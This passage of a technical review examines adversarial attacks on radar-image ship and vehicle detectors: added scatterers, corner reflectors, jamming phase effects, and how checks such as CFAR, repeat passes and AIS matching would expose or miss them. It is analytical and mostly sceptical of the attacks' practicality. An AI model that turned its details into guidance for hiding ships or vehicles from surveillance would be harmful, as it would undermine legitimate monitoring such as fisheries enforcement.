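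The nearest attack study uses optical images. In *Texture- and Shape-based Adversarial Attacks for Overhead Image Vehicle Detection*, Yeghiazaryan, Namburu and colleagues (2024) attacked three kinds of detector while limiting the resolution, area and colours of the patterns. More practical changes tended to make the attacks less effective. Limits on resolution and area also apply to radar, and a SAR attacker would face speckle too.

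### What the added-scatterer studies measured

Attacks on radar images of vehicles have mostly targeted classifiers. Several studies add scatterers, which are objects or parts of objects that return a distinct echo. Peng and colleagues used a standard radar model to simulate how each scatterer would appear, rather than changing arbitrary pixels, and used a program to search for effective positions, strengths and shapes. They attacked eight classifiers on 1,000 MSTAR chips that all eight had labelled correctly.

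In *Realistic Scatterer Based Adversarial Attacks on SAR Image Classifiers*, Ye, Kannan and colleagues (2023) objected that a scatterer in a vehicle's shadow would receive too little of the radar pulse to show up, so their program kept every scatterer on the vehicle. *SAR-PATT* (2024) instead describes changing how strongly parts of a vehicle's surface scatter the pulse. It used computer models of a car, a jeep and a van.

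| Study | Change to the vehicle | Chips misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | One scatterer | 53.7% on average |
| Peng and colleagues | Three scatterers | 87.2% on average |
| Ye and colleagues | Three scatterers, on the vehicle only | 77 to 100%, depending on the classifier |
| *SAR-PATT* | Altered surface | 67.02% (jeep) to 97.87% (car) |

These results show that a few strong, physically plausible echoes can change a classifier's label. Training a classifier on ordinary pixel perturbations left its accuracy against one added scatterer at 39 percent, about the same as without any defence, while training on scatterers raised it to 81 percent. The attack was much weaker against unknown models. Scatterers computed on VGG11 fooled the other seven networks only 33 percent of the time on average.

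As with ULAN, the percentages count wrong labels, not vehicles a detector would miss. An added scatterer makes the vehicle brighter, which should usually help a detector find it. A brighter pixel on the vehicle would not make CFAR miss it, as long as that pixel was outside the reference window. The wrong label still matters if the operator needs to know the type of vehicle.

The chips also leave out most of the clutter problem, because the classifier never has to separate the vehicle from buildings or other vehicles. Peng and colleagues' success rate fell when they moved the scatterers away from their computed positions or changed their strength too much. Ye and colleagues considered only stationary vehicles seen from fixed directions. SAR-PATT tested several viewing angles and found little change, but what it calls the physical world is a ray-tracing simulator. The three vehicles it attacked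 were simulated, while the classifier's other ten classes came from MSTAR, so the networks may have learned to recognise traces of the simulator along with the vehicles.

A Chinese review of attacks on SAR target recognition, *SAR目标识别对抗攻击综述*, classifies the methods of Peng and Ye as "pseudo-physical". The label fits because the attacks follow a model of how radar echoes form, but no radar has recorded the altered vehicles. A newer method, *幅值调制引导的SAR图像对抗样本生成方法*, also keeps the scatterers' brightness within the range the radar can record.

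## Could these attacks be carried out against a working surveillance system?

An attacker could interfere with a surveillance system by altering the stored image, the signal that the radar receives, or the scene itself. Each approach requires different knowledge.

| What the attacker changes | Published attacks | Knowledge of the sensor | Pass time | Knowledge of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
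| The stored image | Image-wide perturbations, RaLP, DPatch, the attenuation patch as tested | Little, because the attacker has the image | Not needed | Its internals, or a similar model |
| The radar signal | Deceptive jamming, the attenuation patch as proposed | Wavelength, pulse shape, satellite position | Needed | None for a plain false target |
| Objects at the scene | Reflectors, added scatterers, SAIPAS | Wavelength and resolution, preferably viewing angle | Not needed if the objects stay in place | None for a plain reflector |

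To optimise a signal or an arrangement of objects, an attacker also needs a model to compute it on, and operators publish a fair amount about theirs. Ai2's *Machine Learning Model*, for example, describes the architecture and input images of Skylight's Faster R-CNN detector. An attacker could use that description to train a substitute model, but an attack that fools the substitute may not fool the real detector, since perturbations transferred poorly between two Faster R-CNN networks on photographs.

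Commercial radar satellites make it harder for an attacker to predict how a target will be imaged. According to *SAIPAS*, the Finnish company ICEYE operated 48 satellites in June 2025. Customers who reserve a pass can change the imaging mode until 40 minutes beforehand, according to ICEYE's July 2026 article *Dark Vessels in Northern Europe*. A pattern tuned to one resolution might therefore be imaged at another.

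### Editing the stored image

Nearly all published attacks on detectors edit an image file. To use one against a coast guard, the attacker would have to break into the operator's computers and change the pixels after the processor forms the image but before the detector runs. Someone with that access may have simpler options, such as deleting a ship from the list of detections or pasting open water over it in the image. An adversarial perturbation is worth the effort mainly if people also look at the image, or if the attacker can reach the images but not the results.

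An attacker can practise on Sentinel-1 scenes from public archives, which are like the ones the operator uses. But the operator can also download a second copy of a scene from these archives and compare the two, which would expose any change the attacker made to the first. This comparison may not be possible for a commercial image, because few people hold copies.

### Placing objects at the scene

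*SAIPAS* reported in November 2025 that nobody had physically demonstrated an attack on a SAR recognition system. A revised text, which cites a page accessed on 6 October 2026, still states this, and no physical test appears to have been published since. *SRAW-Attack*, from January 2026, and the attenuation patch, from April, both altered image files. Armed forces might keep a successful test secret, so the published record is a poor guide to what they can do. The finding also covers only attacks on recognition networks, but plain reflectors have already made a false bridge appear in satellite radar images at Kherson.

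The attack in *SAIPAS* is a simulation, though a fairly complete one. The attacker places the small corner reflectors on and around a military vehicle. The attacker knows the classifier's internals and the radar's specifications but, unlike in earlier studies, does not know the viewing angle. The simulation computes the reflectors' echoes, focuses them as a SAR processor would, and adds the result to real MSTAR images. The fooling rate in the table is the share of correctly labelled images that the classifier mislabels once the reflectors are added.

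| Reflectors | Attacker knows the viewing angle? | Average fooling rate |
|---|---|---|
| Four, arranged at random | No | 7.4% |
| Three, optimised | No | 40.7% |
| Four, optimised | No | 69.1% |
| Eight, optimised | No | 82.2% |
| One, optimised | To within 45 degrees | 47.3% |
| One, optimised | Exactly | 99.2% |

The random arrangement is a good control because its four reflectors also covered all directions, so the difference between 7.4 and 69.1 percent comes from the reflectors' exact positions and angles. The 99.2 percent result is less impressive because the test used the same image the program had optimised the reflector for.

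Like those for the added scatterers, these figures measure how often centred chips were mislabelled, not how often a detector would miss a vehicle. The simulation also used an airborne radar about 5 kilometres away, with 0.3-metre pixels. In the usual Sentinel-1 mode, the vehicle and all four reflectors would normally fit inside one resolution cell, so the image would not show the arrangement that made the attack work.

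The simulation ignores shadows and any echoes that bounce between the vehicle and the reflectors. Because MSTAR images have no absolute brightness scale, it also assumes that a reflector facing the radar is half as bright as a typical vehicle's brightest point. The attack depends on precise placement, so the reflectors may need realigning if the vehicle moves relative to them or its background.

### Changing the radar signal

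The attenuation patch darkens a ship in a finished image, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that a jammer could do the same to a real one. They write the physical version as

$$x_{\text{phy}} = I(s_r + s_j)$$

where $s_r$ is the echo from the scene, $s_j$ the jamming signal, and $I$ the process that turns the received signal into an image. This equation correctly adds the two signals before the processor forms the image. But the experiments never use it. They subtract brightness values from finished images, which is a different operation because radar echoes are waves.

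Suppose that in one resolution cell the ship's echo has amplitude $a$, the jammer's signal has amplitude $b$, and their phases differ by $\phi$. The amplitude in the image is then

$$\sqrt{a^2+b^2+2ab\cos\phi}$$

This equals $a-b$, the subtraction the patch relies on, only when $\phi$ is 180 degrees. With $a=100$ and $b=40$, the result is 60 at 180 degrees, 108 at 90 degrees and 140 at zero. If the phase is random, the signal darkens the cell only 44 percent of the time and raises its energy by 16 percent on average. A jammer that did not account for phase would therefore tend to make the ship brighter.

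To darken the ship reliably, the attacker would need to know the phase of its echo in every cell. The finished images in the experiments contain only brightness, so a pattern computed from them can't include phase. The phases also change when the ship turns by a small fraction of a degree. The usual Sentinel-1 product averages five looks, each with its own phases, so the signal would have to match in all of them.

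The patch's energy constraint limits brightness in the image, not transmitted power, so it does not determine how strong the signal would have to be. The program sets the pattern's average value to a fraction $\tau$ of the average brightness of the pixels it covers, then clips values more than two standard deviations from that average. This is simpler than the sum-of-squares limit used earlier to explain the idea. Zhang and colleagues don't report the value of $\tau$.

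Barrage jamming, which floods a radar with noise, inspired these attacks. The noise doesn't need to match the ship's phase, but it adds brightness. If a ship has a brightness of 400 and the sea 100, noise that adds 300 to both raises them to 700 and 400, so the ship is only 1.75 times as bright as the sea instead of four times. That might hide the ship, but it would also leave a conspicuous bright area in the image. The paper doesn't simulate any jamming signal, so its 41.3 percent miss rate applies only to edited image files.

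Deceptive jamming only has to add brightness, so phase is a smaller obstacle, but the transmitter must be working during the radar's pass. *SAIPAS* also mentions proposals to use metasurfaces, which are engineered surfaces that can change how they reflect a pulse when it arrives, but describes the technology as still in development.

### What services do with a detection

Which attacks are relevant to a surveillance service depends on its design. Global Fishing Watch, a non-profit that publishes maps of vessel activity, uses a CFAR algorithm rather than a neural network to find ships in its main radar dataset. Its *SAR object detections* explains that the algorithm searches the horizontal Sentinel-1 image. A neural network then examines the detections in both polarisations, removes noise and estimates each vessel's length.

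An adversarial pattern can't stop CFAR from flagging a ship that is still much brighter than the sea, but it might make the second network classify the ship as noise. Much like a chip classifier, that network labels objects that another program has already found, so research on fooling SAR classifiers may be more relevant to this service than research on fooling detectors. No published attack appears to target such a filter.

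Global Fishing Watch's *Ask the Expert* describes a neural detector as a second way to find small objects. The organisation's public vessel data lag by about five days, so they are better suited to studying fishing patterns than to intercepting a ship.

ICEYE sells radar images and analysis to governments and other customers. Via Satellite (2026) reports that the company's studies cover a Russian submarine leaving an Arctic base, a small vessel crossing the Mediterranean and a tanker receiving sanctioned oil from another tanker. ICEYE's automated tool gives the approximate size and type of each ship. In July 2026, the company wrote that the tool worked with close-up imaging modes and would soon support wide-area modes. Attacks on wide-area detectors therefore did not yet apply directly to that tool.

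### Checks that don't depend on the network

Operators usually have other evidence besides a single detection. The table shows how the main checks could help when an attack hides a ship from the neural network, and when the network reports a false ship.

| Check | Hidden ship | False ship |
|---|---|---|
| CFAR detector | Finds it if it is still much brighter than the sea; misses it if the attack dimmed it enough | Doesn't flag a faint pattern in an image file; does flag a bright reflector or false echo |
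| Repeat pass | May find it if the attack worked only for one image or angle; misses it if the ship has left | Exposes an echo that vanishes, unless a real ship could have left; doesn't expose a moored reflector |
| Optical image | Can show it in clear daylight; misses it under cloud or at night | Can show that no ship is there, if taken soon enough and sharp enough |
| Analyst | May find it by searching the whole image; misses it when checking only reported detections | May notice a wrong shape or an unlikely place; has little to go on if it is a single bright blob |
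| AIS | Shows a ship that still broadcasts; misses one that doesn't | Lack of a match raises doubt; a false broadcast could remove it |

A CFAR detector is most useful against attacks that rely on a pattern. In the earlier example, the sea gave a threshold of 200 and the ship had a brightness of 400. An attack that dims the ship by 40 percent leaves it at 240, so CFAR still finds it even if the pattern fools the network. Dimming it by 60 percent leaves it at 160, and both detectors may miss it. A service described by ESA runs traditional and deep learning detectors on the same radar data. It also locates ships by their navigation radar signals, so it can find a ship that has switched off AIS if the ship's radar is on.

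Repeat passes are harder to use at sea than on land. A ship travelling at 10 knots covers about 220 kilometres in 12 hours, so its absence from the next image proves little. Global Fishing Watch notes that Sentinel-1 mostly images coastal waters, and some of them more often than others. Repeat passes are easier to use for fixed objects. Global Fishing Watch looks for offshore structures in composites that give each pixel its median value over six months of images. A reflector that stayed in one place for most of that period would probably appear in the composite as a structure, while one that stayed for a week would not.

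Optical images are valuable because a false radar echo doesn't create a visible ship, but they have errors of their own. Vargas Poulsen (2026), in *Ask Global Fishing Watch*, describes a detector for boats 5 to 10 metres long, which cover only a few pixels in images with 3-metre resolution. Sun glint, whitecaps and wakes are easily confused with boats that small. A real vessel can also appear in one type of image and not the other. Global Fishing Watch's *An AI Breakthrough in Ocean Monitoring* notes that boats made of wood or fibreglass were hard to see in its 20-metre radar images, so a boat visible only in the optical image isn't necessarily a sign of an attack.

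ICEYE says its automated tool reduces the need for optical confirmation. This saves time, especially in northern waters with long nights and persistent cloud, but a customer who stops requesting optical images loses a check that radar deception can't easily affect.

Analysts who start from an automated list of detections can reject a false ship, but nothing on the list directs them to a hidden one. Microwave Journal's *ICEYE and SATIM Announce Detect and Classify Product for AI-Powered Analysis* describes a detection tool meant to shorten manual analysis and to serve people who are not SAR experts. SAR images are also hard for people to read, and *SAIPAS* argues that attackers therefore have less need to make their changes visually subtle.

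### How well do ships match their broadcasts?

AIS is the most common cross-check, and *Dark Ship Detection via Optical and SAR Collaboration* (2025) shows how it works in a busy shipping lane. The study used two 5-metre-resolution radar images of the Bohai Strait in northern China, which the Gaofen-3B satellite took at 06:08 on 31 October 2024. A YOLOv11 network searched them for ships, and researchers corrected its results by hand.

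| Result | Number |
|---|---|
| Objects the network reported | 208 |
| False detections among them | 30 |
| Ships the network missed | 86 |
| Ships after correction by hand | 264 |
| Ships matched with an AIS vessel | 196 |
| Ships without a match | 68 |
| Vessels on AIS in the area | 464 |
| AIS vessels without a match | 268 |

On test images from two public datasets, the network's average precision at 50% overlap (AP50) was 0.903. In the strait, it found only 178 of the 264 ships (67%), even without any attack. Most of the missed ships were shorter than 50 metres, and most of the false detections were wind power facilities or waves.

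To match ships with broadcasts, the program first estimates where each AIS vessel was when the satellite took the image. It then gives every possible pair a cost:

$$c = 1-\sum_i \lambda_i\,e^{-d_i^2/\mu_i^2}$$

Here $d_i$ is the difference in position, length, width or course between the image and AIS, $\mu_i$ is a threshold for that difference, and $\lambda_i$ is its weight. The weights are 0.5 for position, 0.2 each for length and course, and 0.1 for width. The program chooses the set of pairs with the lowest total cost and rejects any pair whose cost is too high.

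The position threshold is 500 metres. If a ship's size and course match its AIS broadcast perfectly and its position is 80 metres off, the mismatch score is 0.01. But a ship moving at 15 knots may appear about 700 metres from its true position. Its score is then 0.43, and the program may leave it unmatched or pair it with another vessel. Software could reduce this error by predicting the shift from the broadcast speed and course.

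The program matched 196 of the 264 ships, or 74.24 percent. The 264 ships include the 86 that the network missed and exclude its 30 false detections, so this figure is not the share of the network's detections that had a match. Of the 196 matches, 91.33 percent were right, so 17 ships received the wrong identity. A wrong match can also make a ship that is broadcasting look dark, if the program assigns its broadcast to another ship.

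The study matched a much higher share of ships in its optical images, 121 of 126, or 96.03 percent. Those images were taken on a March morning more than seven months before the radar images, so the two sensors were not tested on the same ships. The traffic also differed, with vessels shorter than 50 metres making up 6 percent of the matched ships in the optical images and 65 percent in the radar images. Small fishing boats often lack AIS or fail to report.

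Given these numbers, AIS is little help in finding one hidden ship. If an attack hid a ship that was still broadcasting, its AIS position would be added to 268 others where the program had found no ship in the images. These mismatches may have ordinary causes, according to the study, including bridges or mountains that block the view, errors in AIS positions, and poor image quality. If the hidden ship had switched off AIS, it would appear in neither the AIS data nor the program's detections.

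Estimating how many ships a radar misses is easier than finding a particular missed ship. *Revealing the global longline fleet with satellite* (Kroodsma et al., 2022) compared AIS broadcasts with 24 radar images covering about 1.2 million square kilometres of the Pacific and Indian Oceans. Its estimate of how many fishing vessels weren't broadcasting allowed for those the radar had failed to detect, but a patrol could not have used the estimate to find them.

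A detection without an AIS match can also have many explanations. The 2025 study defines dark ships as vessels that switch off AIS or consistently evade signal collection, but its method counts all 68 unmatched ships as dark. It compares their proportions with those of matched vessels and estimates that 48 were fishing boats. Global Fishing Watch's *SAR vessel detections* notes that whether a vessel must carry AIS depends on its country, size and activity, so some of these boats may have broken no rule.

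Without manual correction, an operator's list would be even less certain. The study doesn't report how many of the 68 unmatched ships were among the 178 the network found, so the number could be anywhere from 0 to 68. If the 30 false detections also had no match, the raw list would contain between 30 and 98 unmatched detections, and at least 31 percent of them would be turbines, waves or other false alarms. A fabricated ship would look much like the others. An unmatched detection is a reason to look again, but it doesn't prove that a ship has gone dark or that someone has fabricated one.
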